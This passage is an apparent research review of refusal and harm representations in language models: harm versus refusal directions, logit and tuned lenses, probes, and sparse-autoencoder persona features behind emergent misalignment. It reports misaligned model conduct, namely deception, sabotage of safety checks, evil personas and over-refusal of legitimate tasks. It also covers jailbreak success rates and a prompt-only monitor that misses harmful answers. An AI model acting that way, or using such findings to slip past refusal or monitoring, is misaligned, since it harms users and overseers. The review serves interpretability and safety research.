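Zhao and colleagues noticed that refusal can depend on the formatting tokens that follow an instruction, even though the model has already processed the whole instruction by then. This made them doubt the common assumption that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole input. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

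Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone could not show that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion test to distinguish them. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Perceived harm, which ordinarily leads to refusal, should lead to "Certainly" in this test, so the harmfulness direction should push the answer toward "Certainly" and the refusal direction should push it toward "No".

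Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

The results for the harmfulness direction are good evidence that it affects the model's judgement. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret, because that direction seems to favour the word "No" whatever the instruction, so the model's answer for a harmless instruction would stay the same even if its judgement had changed. A reader of the forum post about the work objected that "No" is an ordinary answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mainly makes models produce refusal words, and that it is an open question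 whether models also represent the broader idea of declining to answer.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test on newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, in a comparison with random directions of the same strength, the harm direction reversed no answers in Llama and pushed them towards "safe", so the causal evidence from this replication comes only from Qwen.

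Reading harm at the last token of the instruction is also problematic because harmful and harmless instructions may end in different words or punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of this token explained how strongly instructions projected onto the harm direction. But some signal remained after the researchers subtracted the average projection for each final token. For 21 of the training recipes, the adjusted projections still had a mean correlation of 0.74 between models trained on the same data, about as high as for the refusal direction.

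Two further results suggest that harm recognition can persist when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this hardly changed how the models' activations grouped by harmfulness. Their detector classifies an instruction by the group its activation falls into. Using Qwen2's activations, it caught 75 per cent of harmful prompts disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

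### Where the two directions diverge

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by token position. Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) computed the harm and refusal directions at every layer to see how the separation depends on depth. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. This resembles the hypothesized pattern of a shared representation in the middle layers and separate ones later, except that the hypothesis concerns different kinds of harm, such as fraud and malware, rather than harm and refusal. The similarity in the middle layers could also come partly from the prompts, since both directions contain whatever distinguishes AdvBench from UltraChat.

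The pattern does not hold in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its cosines stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 at most layers, rising slightly around layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at the last layer, 28. Chua and colleagues also computed harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. Between layers 12 and 27, the cosine between these directions fell from 0.45 to 0.27 in Llama but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen. Late divergence is therefore not a general property of transformers of this size.

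While the model read some jailbreak prompts, the harm direction derived from the answers barely activated, but it activated strongly once the model was writing the harmful answer. A monitor that checks only the prompt would miss these cases.

As a defence, Chua and colleagues fine-tune a model so that harmful inputs activate both directions together, in the prompt and in the answer, while harmless inputs activate neither. This lowered the average success rate of four types of attack from 43 to 9 per cent in Llama and from 63 to 13 per cent in Qwen, with little change in general ability.

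### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson studied how much of what a model represents about a request affects its refusal. The study covered four models, with the strongest test in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. He used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. For each pair, he copied part of the signal reaching the last formatting token in one request into the other and measured how much refusal and moral judgement changed.

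He limited the copying to a few directions that represent moral content. The table shows the effect as a share of the effect of copying everything.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Copying more directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. A single harm direction accounted for 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, while its judgement also uses broader moral content. The gap between judgement and refusal is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and a confidence interval for a closely related difference includes zero. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests, so there was little refusal to explain.

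Not all the other models fit this account. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moral content had nearly the same effect on refusal (85 per cent) as on judgement (79 per cent), and a single harm direction reproduced only 59 per cent of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was in between, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it resembles OLMo or Llama. For GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the evidence is only correlational. During the reasoning, its refusal direction was closer to harm (cosine 0.49) than to other moral content (0.13).

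Reblitz-Richardson also found that the timing differed between Llama and OLMo. In Llama, replacing harmful content with harmless content lowered refusal consistently below layer 15 but not at layer 16, so refusal seems to be determined by about the middle of the network. In OLMo, the same replacement still affected refusal at the layer where he measured the model's decision.

Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction at a single layer of Llama for 200 jailbreak prompts that the model would normally refuse. Removing it where the harm score rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, lowered the refusal rate from 94.5 to 61 per cent. Removing it at layer 4 lowered the rate only to 89 per cent, and at layer 30 to 88 per cent. Together with the divergence that Chua and colleagues measured, this suggests that the harm signal influences refusal mainly in Llama's middle layers and matters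 less once the decision has formed.

### Specific information in early layers

According to the hypothesis, specific information should become readable later than general information. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found the reverse order for a different kind of specific information, the task in a prompt. The paper studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate task, such as classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence, because the text contains sensitive words.

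The prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct covered five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decryption and answering questions from documents. A linear probe identified the task with 80 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent by layer 6. Accuracy in predicting whether the model would wrongly refuse rose more gradually and was highest in the middle layers.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because tasks are not kinds of harm. Each task also used a fixed template, such as a request to translate the following sentence, so the first few words were enough to identify it. Maskey and colleagues point this out, and they give a similar warning about a probe that distinguished over-refusals from correct refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, since the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

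Their clustering measurements are a little more informative. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. When Llama's activations were grouped by the five tasks, the score peaked at 0.45 at layer 12, about 38 per cent of the way through the model. This is within the region where general representations should appear under the hypothesis, although the templates could account for much of the separation between tasks. When the activations within a task were grouped by whether the prompt was refused or answered, the score peaked later and reached only 0.17.

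Across tasks, a single direction captured 79.7 per cent of the variation among the directions for correct refusal, but the directions for over-refusal differed from task to task. A model can therefore have a general signal for one type of refusal and task-specific signals for another at the same depth.

Maskey and colleagues also found that steering Llama at layer 30 alone, near the end of the model, lowered over-refusal from 55 to about 18 per cent. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that removing the harm direction at that layer had little effect on refusal. The prompts and interventions differ, but both results are consistent with the late layers still controlling whether the model refuses, even though the harm signal has already had most of its effect.

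### Self-harm in the last layers

The study with the latest peak concerns a single domain. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, report that information about self-harm "crystallizes" at 93 to 97 per cent of a model's depth, which is the last 3 to 7 per cent. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on two sets of social media posts. In every case, the most accurate probe was at the last or second-to-last layer. (The range of 93 to 97 per cent seems to come from counting layers from zero.)

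This result appears to support late, domain-specific representations, but it depends on how the researchers measured depth. They trained a probe at each layer and reported the layer with the highest AUROC. That layer does not show where the information is concentrated, because if accuracy rises slowly throughout a model, the best layer will be near the end even when most of the information was readable much earlier.

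Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also used a second measure, Cohen's d. It takes the distance between the average projections of the two groups onto the difference-of-means direction and divides it by their typical spread:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

On one dataset, d in Llama-3.2-3B peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 of 28. At layer 27, where the probe did best, d was 2.08. If the projections follow normal distributions with equal spread, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.93. The probe at layer 27 reached 0.97. So a single direction at layer 14 separated the posts nearly as well as the best probe, which can combine weak signals from many directions.

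The data also differ from those in the other studies because the models read posts in which people described their own distress rather than harmful requests. Recognising such a post is closer to judging someone's state of mind than to judging whether a request is dangerous. Many of the probes' errors involved figurative language, news reports or posts about mental health awareness, which may require more context to classify than a request with obvious wording.

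The study did not measure general harm, so even a clear peak near the end would not show that information about general harm appears first. One of its datasets has labels for other sensitive topics, including drugs, sex and profanity, but the comparison posts for that dataset contained none of them, so a probe could succeed by detecting sensitive content in general. Comparing self-harm posts with posts about drugs at every layer would test more directly when information specific to self-harm appears.

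### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information in a model's activations that the model may never use. In OLMo-3, for example, moral content in the activations strongly affected the model's judgements, but most of that content had little influence on refusal. A monitor could therefore read the content accurately and still predict refusals badly.

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses the harm signal, but they can fail to detect that use. If a researcher removes a direction at layer 4, later layers may rebuild the signal from other tokens. If the researcher removes it at layer 30, the signal may already have affected the output through other directions. The small effects that Mohammad and Bayazıt found at those layers therefore do not prove that the model ignores the harm information there.

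A control task helps with a different problem, which is that a probe may be powerful enough to learn almost any labelling. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels without meaning and compares the results:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

The control labels must depend on a feature that recurs across prompts, or the probe could not predict them for new prompts. For harm, one could randomly assign each possible final word to one of two groups and label each prompt by its final word's group. If a probe at layer 3 reached 95 per cent accuracy on harm and 90 per cent on these arbitrary groups, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and its success on harm might come from recognising words. Even high selectivity would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

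Matched prompts, such as Park and colleagues' pairs, remove surface cues from the data instead. A test of the hypothesis should also match harmful requests across domains, so that a request about fraud and one about malware are worded as similarly as possible.

Cosine similarities need a control too, because activations at some positions vary along only a few axes. One measure of this is the participation ratio,

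(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along axis i. It equals 15 if the variance is spread evenly over 15 axes. At the last formatting token before the answer, Reblitz-Richardson found values between 8.6 and 14.7 in his four models, compared with more than 33 at tokens in the text itself for the three models he compared. In a space with thousands of equally used dimensions, random directions have cosines close to zero. At this token, 5 per cent of the random directions he used for comparison had cosines above 0.41 in OLMo and above 0.51 in Llama. A cosine of 0.3 between harm and refusal there could therefore be chance, while the same value at a token in the instruction might reflect a real connection.

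## Reading intermediate layers as vocabulary

Unlike the probes and harm directions described so far, the logit lens doesn't require a researcher to decide in advance which property to look for. It converts the activation at an intermediate layer into scores over the model's vocabulary, as if the model had to produce its next word at that layer. This makes it useful for finding the layer at which a refusal starts to form, but much less useful for finding concepts of harm.

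### The logit lens step by step

The calculation repeats what a model does after its last layer. One takes the vector h(l) at some token position, applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(h(l))

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the most probable tokens are the lens's reading of that layer. At the last layer, the reading must match the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of models that have to avoid a particular word, reports checking this match for every prompt.

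For example, suppose the vocabulary has three words, "sorry", "sure" and "the", and each vector has three entries. The first entry raises the score of "sorry" and lowers that of "sure" by the same amount, the second raises the score of "the", and the third affects no word. Suppose a request about fraud produces the vector (1, 5, 1) at layer 10 and (5, 1, 1) at layer 30. Normalisation divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 3 in both cases.

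| Layer | Normalised vector | "sorry" | "sure" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.33, 1.67, 0.33) | 19% | 10% | 71% |
| 30 | (1.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 77% | 3% | 20% |

The most likely word changes from "the" to "sorry". A request about malware with the vectors (1, 5, −1) and (5, 1, −1) would give the same percentages. A linear probe could distinguish the two requests at both layers using the third entry, but the lens could not.

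### Correcting the lens for each layer

The plain lens treats every vector as if it were already in the format of the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why this often fails in early layers. The lens leaves out everything that later layers would add, which may not average to zero. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer, and a few entries with very large variance can distort the scores at some layers.

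The errors can be large. On a sample text, the plain lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

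The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues start with A_l as the identity matrix. They then train A_l and the vector b_l on ordinary text to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final output, keeping the model's own weights fixed.

In the three-word example, suppose the model stores its leaning towards an apology in the second entry at layer 10, and later layers move it to the first. The reading "the" is then wrong. A correction matrix that swaps the first two entries turns (1, 5, 1) into (5, 1, 1), and the lens correctly gives "sorry" 77 per cent. The lens still does not show the third entry, and training the correction would not change this, because that entry does not affect the next word.

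Even corrected readings reveal little about early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Wikipedia text in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Later layers changed almost 80 per cent of these early predictions. If the lens shows "the" at layer 2 for a harmful request, this is probably just a default prediction.

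### Three proposed stages of refusal

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, combined the plain lens with simple classifiers and proposed that refusal develops in three stages. Early layers detect harmful requests, middle layers associate them with a negative tone, and late layers turn this tone into the words of a refusal. The study covered base and chat models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

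For the early stage, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the activation at the last token. The harmful prompts came from three safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80 per cent after it and exceeded 95 per cent within a few layers. Because accuracy was about the same in base models, they concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and not from safety training.

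They took the chance-level accuracy before the first layer as evidence that the classifiers were not overfitting. But in a model's chat format every prompt ends with the same formatting token, so the vectors at that token are all identical before the first layer, and no classifier could succeed. From the first layer on, attention adds information from the rest of the prompt, and the classifiers may simply have learned to tell the prompts' writers apart.

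The evidence for the middle stage comes from the lens. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the lens produced meaningless tokens in the first layers, words with a positive or negative tone at about layers 16 to 24, and the openings of replies in the final layers. In the base model, it produced words such as "answer" in the middle layers for both harmful and harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the association with tone to safety training.

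They also measured how uniform the readings were. At each layer, they counted how often each token appeared among the lens's top five over all harmful prompts, took the five most frequent tokens, and averaged the shares of prompts in which these appeared:

C = (share₁ + share₂ + share₃ + share₄ + share₅) / 5

If the same five tokens ranked highest for every prompt, C would be 1. Averaged over eight middle layers, C was 0.81 in Llama-2-13b-chat, where about 1 per cent of jailbreak prompts succeeded, and 0.25 in Vicuna-7b, where 65 per cent did. Across seven models, C correlated at −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreaks and at −0.52 with that of plain harmful requests. With so few models, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. More thorough safety training could also make the readings more uniform and the models safer, even if the tone words play no role in refusal.

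To test the middle stage causally, Zhou and colleagues replaced a middle-layer activation for harmful requests with one from a harmless request. The rate of harmful answers rose from 11 to 79 per cent in Vicuna-7b, but only from 0 to 2 per cent in Llama-2-7b-chat. The replacement changed the whole vector, so the experiment does not show that tone caused the increase.

### Later evidence on the three stages

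Other researchers dispute that recognition comes early. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares pairs of normal prompts with pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. In the lower layers, the activations differed by similar amounts in both kinds of pair, and these amounts diverged only from the middle layers. The two results are compatible, because a classifier can rely on a small difference along one direction that hardly changes the overall distance between two activations. The layer at which recognition appears to begin therefore depends partly on how it is measured.

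There is better evidence that recognising harm is separate from refusing. *SafeDepth* (2026) took prompts that a probe at layer 16 strongly identified as harmful, then changed whether the model ran or skipped one later layer. For some prompts, this switched the model between refusing and complying, while another 170 refusals stayed the same.

A middle stage of positive or negative tone has less support. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses a newer variant, the Jacobian lens. According to *DANGERLENS* (2026), this lens multiplies an activation by a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers, averaged over many texts, before converting it into words. For one dangerous prompt, the readings of a safety-tuned model were full of words such as "Sorry" and "apologize" by layers 18 to 24, while those of the base model contained punctuation and ordinary continuations. This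 is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that refusal words come from safety training. But the middle layers of both models contained mostly formatting tokens and fragments of characters rather than words with a positive or negative tone. This prompt had the largest difference between the two models, so it may not be typical.

If middle layers do link harm to refusal, the link may form before the tone words appear. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar near layer 12, earlier than the layers where the tone words appeared in a Llama-2 model of the same depth.

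The late stage does not hold for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to such models as they began to respond to harmful requests. In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" became the top-ranked words and refusal words fell, whether or not the model eventually refused. In the last layer, these two words had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, leaving almost none for other words. The first word is therefore a weak predictor of whether these models will refuse.

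### When "sorry" becomes the leading word

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, used the plain lens to find the layers where refusal words become the top prediction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. In 17 refusals, they tracked "sorry", the third token of the answer, and the word that begins the refusal proper, such as "cannot", which is usually the seventh. At layer 18, neither word was the top prediction in any refusal. At layer 22, "sorry" ranked first in 14 refusals and the other word in 10. By layer 23, "sorry" ranked first in all 17.

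Howard and colleagues point out that these layers do not show where the model decides to refuse. By the third token, the model has already written "I'm", and 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful test prompts open with "I'm sorry, but I". So the lens may show little more than the completion of a stock phrase.

The late arrival may not be specific to refusal either. In a 28-layer model, *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that the probability of the word under study stayed near zero through layer 21 and rose from layer 22. In models of this depth, most of the less predictable words may become probable only around that layer.

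A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted refusal with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in all seven models that Howard and colleagues tested, so information about the coming refusal is present before the model writes anything. But in Qwen2.5 this probe also read layer 22, so the result does not show that refusal is determined before the layer where "sorry" becomes the leading token.

### Harm categories behind the same words

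Howard and colleagues also trained a linear readout to identify ten categories of harm, including violence, hate, controlled substances and privacy, from Qwen2.5's activations at the last token of each prompt. They trained it on 10,583 prompts and tested it on 982, all of them harmful.

Layer 22 again performed best on separate validation data. Its macro AUROC, the average over the ten categories, was 0.937 on the test prompts, compared with 0.497 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Harassment was the hardest category to identify (0.889) and hate the easiest (0.972).

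Around the same layer, the lens showed "sorry" as the leading word for refused requests about malware, fraud and privacy. The two measurements used different datasets and token positions, so they do not describe exactly the same activations. But the leading word would be just as uninformative about the kind of harm at the last token of the prompt, where the model's final prediction was "I" for at least 87 of the 91 refused requests. Someone looking only at the leading words could wrongly conclude that the late layers represented all kinds of harm in the same way.

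The lens's full output may still contain the category information. In the three-word example, the third entry affected no score, but a real vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has entries (3,584 in this model), so the complete list of scores can preserve nearly everything in the activation. The differences between categories may be among words too far down the list for anyone to look at. Sometimes they do reach the top. In one comparison in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, safety tuning brought "crimes", "addictions" and "drugs" into the leading words at layer 24.

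As expected, the prediction that categories become readable only in later layers fails if taken literally. The readout's macro AUROC was already 0.903 at the first layer and rose by only 0.034 up to layer 22, probably because the wording of the prompts indicates their category. Shuffling the labels does not control for this.

### Concepts without a word

The lens is best suited to studying how a model approaches its output. It could show, for instance, whether refusals of fraud and of violence form at different layers. An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the lens's readings can match what a model does. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. At later layers,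 it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. This switch occurred near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid answers highest.

A general concept of harm is much harder to find this way. "This would hurt someone" is not a single token. Even the name of a category may take several tokens, and researchers then often track only the first. Tools that translate activations into whole sentences could avoid this problem. Later layers may also use a concept that does not yet point towards any word. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word, and that later layers may overwrite a word that does. The model may therefore have a general representation of harm at layer 12 even if the lens shows no harm-related words there.

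## Persona features found with sparse autoencoders in middle layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that have no matching word, which the logit lens cannot. Researchers who used SAEs to study emergent misalignment found persona features in middle layers, for characters such as villains and sarcastic advisers. These features become more active after training on bad advice about quite different subjects. This fits the hypothesis that middle layers contain a general representation of harm, but it would be strong evidence only if the researchers had searched the rest of the model just as thoroughly and had not favoured general features when choosing what to report.

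### Model diffing in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (ICLR 2026) used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after further training. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text because they expected the features behind emergent misalignment to exist before any fine-tuning. The SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

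For each of eight advice domains, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. The obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Another dataset contained insecure code. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on each dataset, they searched for the relevant features in four steps.

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. For each feature j, they computed the change in average activation, Δ_j = mean a_j (after) − mean a_j (before).
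2. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at a fixed strength. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest one that left at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. They then selected the ten most effective features.
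4. They interpreted the ten features by looking at the texts that activated them most.

Adding any of the ten directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

### The toxic persona

The most effective feature had only the tenth-largest increase. In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreak prompts, especially those that ask the model to play a character without restrictions. It distinguishes these prompts from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this feature, the model answered like a comically evil villain, so they called the feature the "toxic persona".

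Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction. They include sarcastic bad advice, satire, understatement, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. Their directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, but they are not duplicates.

Increased activation of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whether the training data concerned health, law, cars or code. Activation rose even when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers at that level.

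Wang and colleagues also tested why such different datasets would strengthen the same feature. They steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on every incorrect-advice dataset and worsened on almost every correct one. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours activating this feature, plausibly because a malicious character would give bad advice on any subject. (A competing explanation, based on superposition, is that the training data activate features whose directions happen to lie close to toxic ones.)

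The toxic persona does not account for all the misalignment. According to OpenAI, subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Transferring it to a model with the same pretraining caused broad misalignment, though only in 2.83 per cent of answers. Whether fine-tuning used this direction depended on the training method.

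### Differences between the training datasets

The ten features responded differently to different datasets. Obviously incorrect advice tended to strengthen the features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, while subtly incorrect advice tended to strengthen the one for understatement. The insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern. It also behaved differently, talking more about control and privacy violations and giving harmful advice less often. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because they generated the code data differently.

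The ten features distinguish the advice datasets more by the style of their errors than by their subject. None of the features stands for bad medical or bad legal advice, but the search was unlikely to find such features even if GPT-4o has them. Its third step kept features that caused misalignment on broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A feature for wrong advice about brakes would hardly affect those answers.

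The features found depend on the prompts used in the search. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. It scored zero on their usual misalignment measure but became more deceptive and more likely to disable safety checks. When they repeated the search with prompts about these behaviours, they found a feature for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Steering with the crime feature increased sabotage of safety checks more than steering with any other candidate. The middle layer therefore also contains narrower harm-related features that the original search did not select.

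### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training both on bad medical advice. They subtracted the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last token before the answer, then looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to this difference. In both models they found features for villains, manipulation, sarcasm and similar traits. Setting ten selected features to zero at one layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

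Most of the top 200 features recurred when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 appeared every time, including all ten selected features. In Qwen, 158 appeared every time, but these included only five of the ten selected features.

The researchers were surprised that the same features also became more active after training on good medical advice, although less so. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression. Because an increase in a persona feature's activity is not specific to harmful training, a model trained on good advice is a better baseline than the original model.

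Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used such a baseline. They trained four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice and compared each with a copy trained on good advice in the same domain:

Δ_j = mean a_j (bad advice) − mean a_j (good advice)

With this comparison, features that become more active merely because the model has read more about medicine largely cancel out.

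Each fine-tuned model gave 240 answers to eight open questions, and a judge model rated them. Models fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 16.67 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 per cent, or one answer, for models fine-tuned on good advice. The table gives the layers that Vetter and colleagues examined and the highest misalignment they produced by steering a good-advice model with a single feature.

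| Model | Layers examined | Relative depth | Main layer | Misaligned after training | Misaligned with best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7, 11, 15 of 32 | 22%, 34%, 47% | 11 | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11, 15 of 28 | 39%, 54% | 15 | 21–27% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9, 20 of 42 | 21%, 48% | 20 | 17–28% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 40 of 62 | 50%, 65% | 31 | 25–35% | 62% |

The feature behind the 62 per cent in Gemma 3 activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Adding this feature made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, which it sometimes described as hypothetical. Gemma 2 had no single equivalent. One of its strongest features produced megalomaniac declarations, another produced moral rules about gender, and a third produced calls for collective action.

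Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidate features, partly by their descriptions, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added. To check that the effect did not come from steering itself, they also tested 50 features per model, drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most. On average, the random features produced at most 0.06 per cent misaligned answers in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20 per cent in Qwen. The chosen features averaged 4.63 per cent in Gemma 2, 2.22 per cent in Llama and 3.28 per cent in Qwen. Vetter and colleagues give no such averages for Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result. Most of the chosen features had little effect, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict the size of its effect.

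Subtracting features from the misaligned models often reduced misalignment, but the effect varied by domain. In Gemma 2, subtracting the feature for megalomaniac declarations brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all three domains. In Gemma 3, subtracting the strongest feature lowered misalignment from 35 to 5 per cent after medical training and from 27 to 6 per cent after security training, but only from 25 to 16 per cent after legal training. In Qwen, subtracting the strongest feature lowered the legal model's misalignment only from 21 to 18 per cent. A feature can thus cause broad misalignment even if not every misaligned model depends on it.

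Vetter and colleagues also searched one million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the causal features. The villain and domination features responded mainly to a few topics. The sarcasm features responded to documents with the same mocking tone on many subjects, and for some features no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents. This is better evidence of generality than recurrence after training, because the documents are unrelated to the three advice datasets. But the documents share a way of speaking, which is different from a concept of harm.

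The models did not reliably become misaligned when trained on such documents, but they did when trained on artificial questions and answers based on them, with up to 10.42 per cent of answers misaligned in Gemma 3. One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

### Features of the helpful assistant

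Fine-tuning that gives the assistant a new character may also weaken the old one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same SAE for GPT-4o's middle layer to study the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The ten of these that best restored good behaviour when added back mostly concerned answering questions and giving advice.

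The feature whose activation fell most responds to instructional, explanatory text. It is the most active feature at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona". Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, while keeping incoherent answers below 1 per cent.

Many of these features had only a limited ability to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when OpenAI subtracted them. But adding the toxic persona feature increases misalignment, and subtracting it reduces misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona features drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

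Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in the open models, where training on bad advice weakened features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity. In Llama after medical training, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.92 to 1.67 per cent.

This complicates the idea that the middle layers contain one general representation of harm. The misaligned models share a weaker version of the usual assistant persona, which includes features unrelated to harm, such as one for clear, practical explanations. A direction that separates misaligned from aligned models could therefore represent the loss of this persona as much as the presence of a harmful one.

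### How selection favours general features

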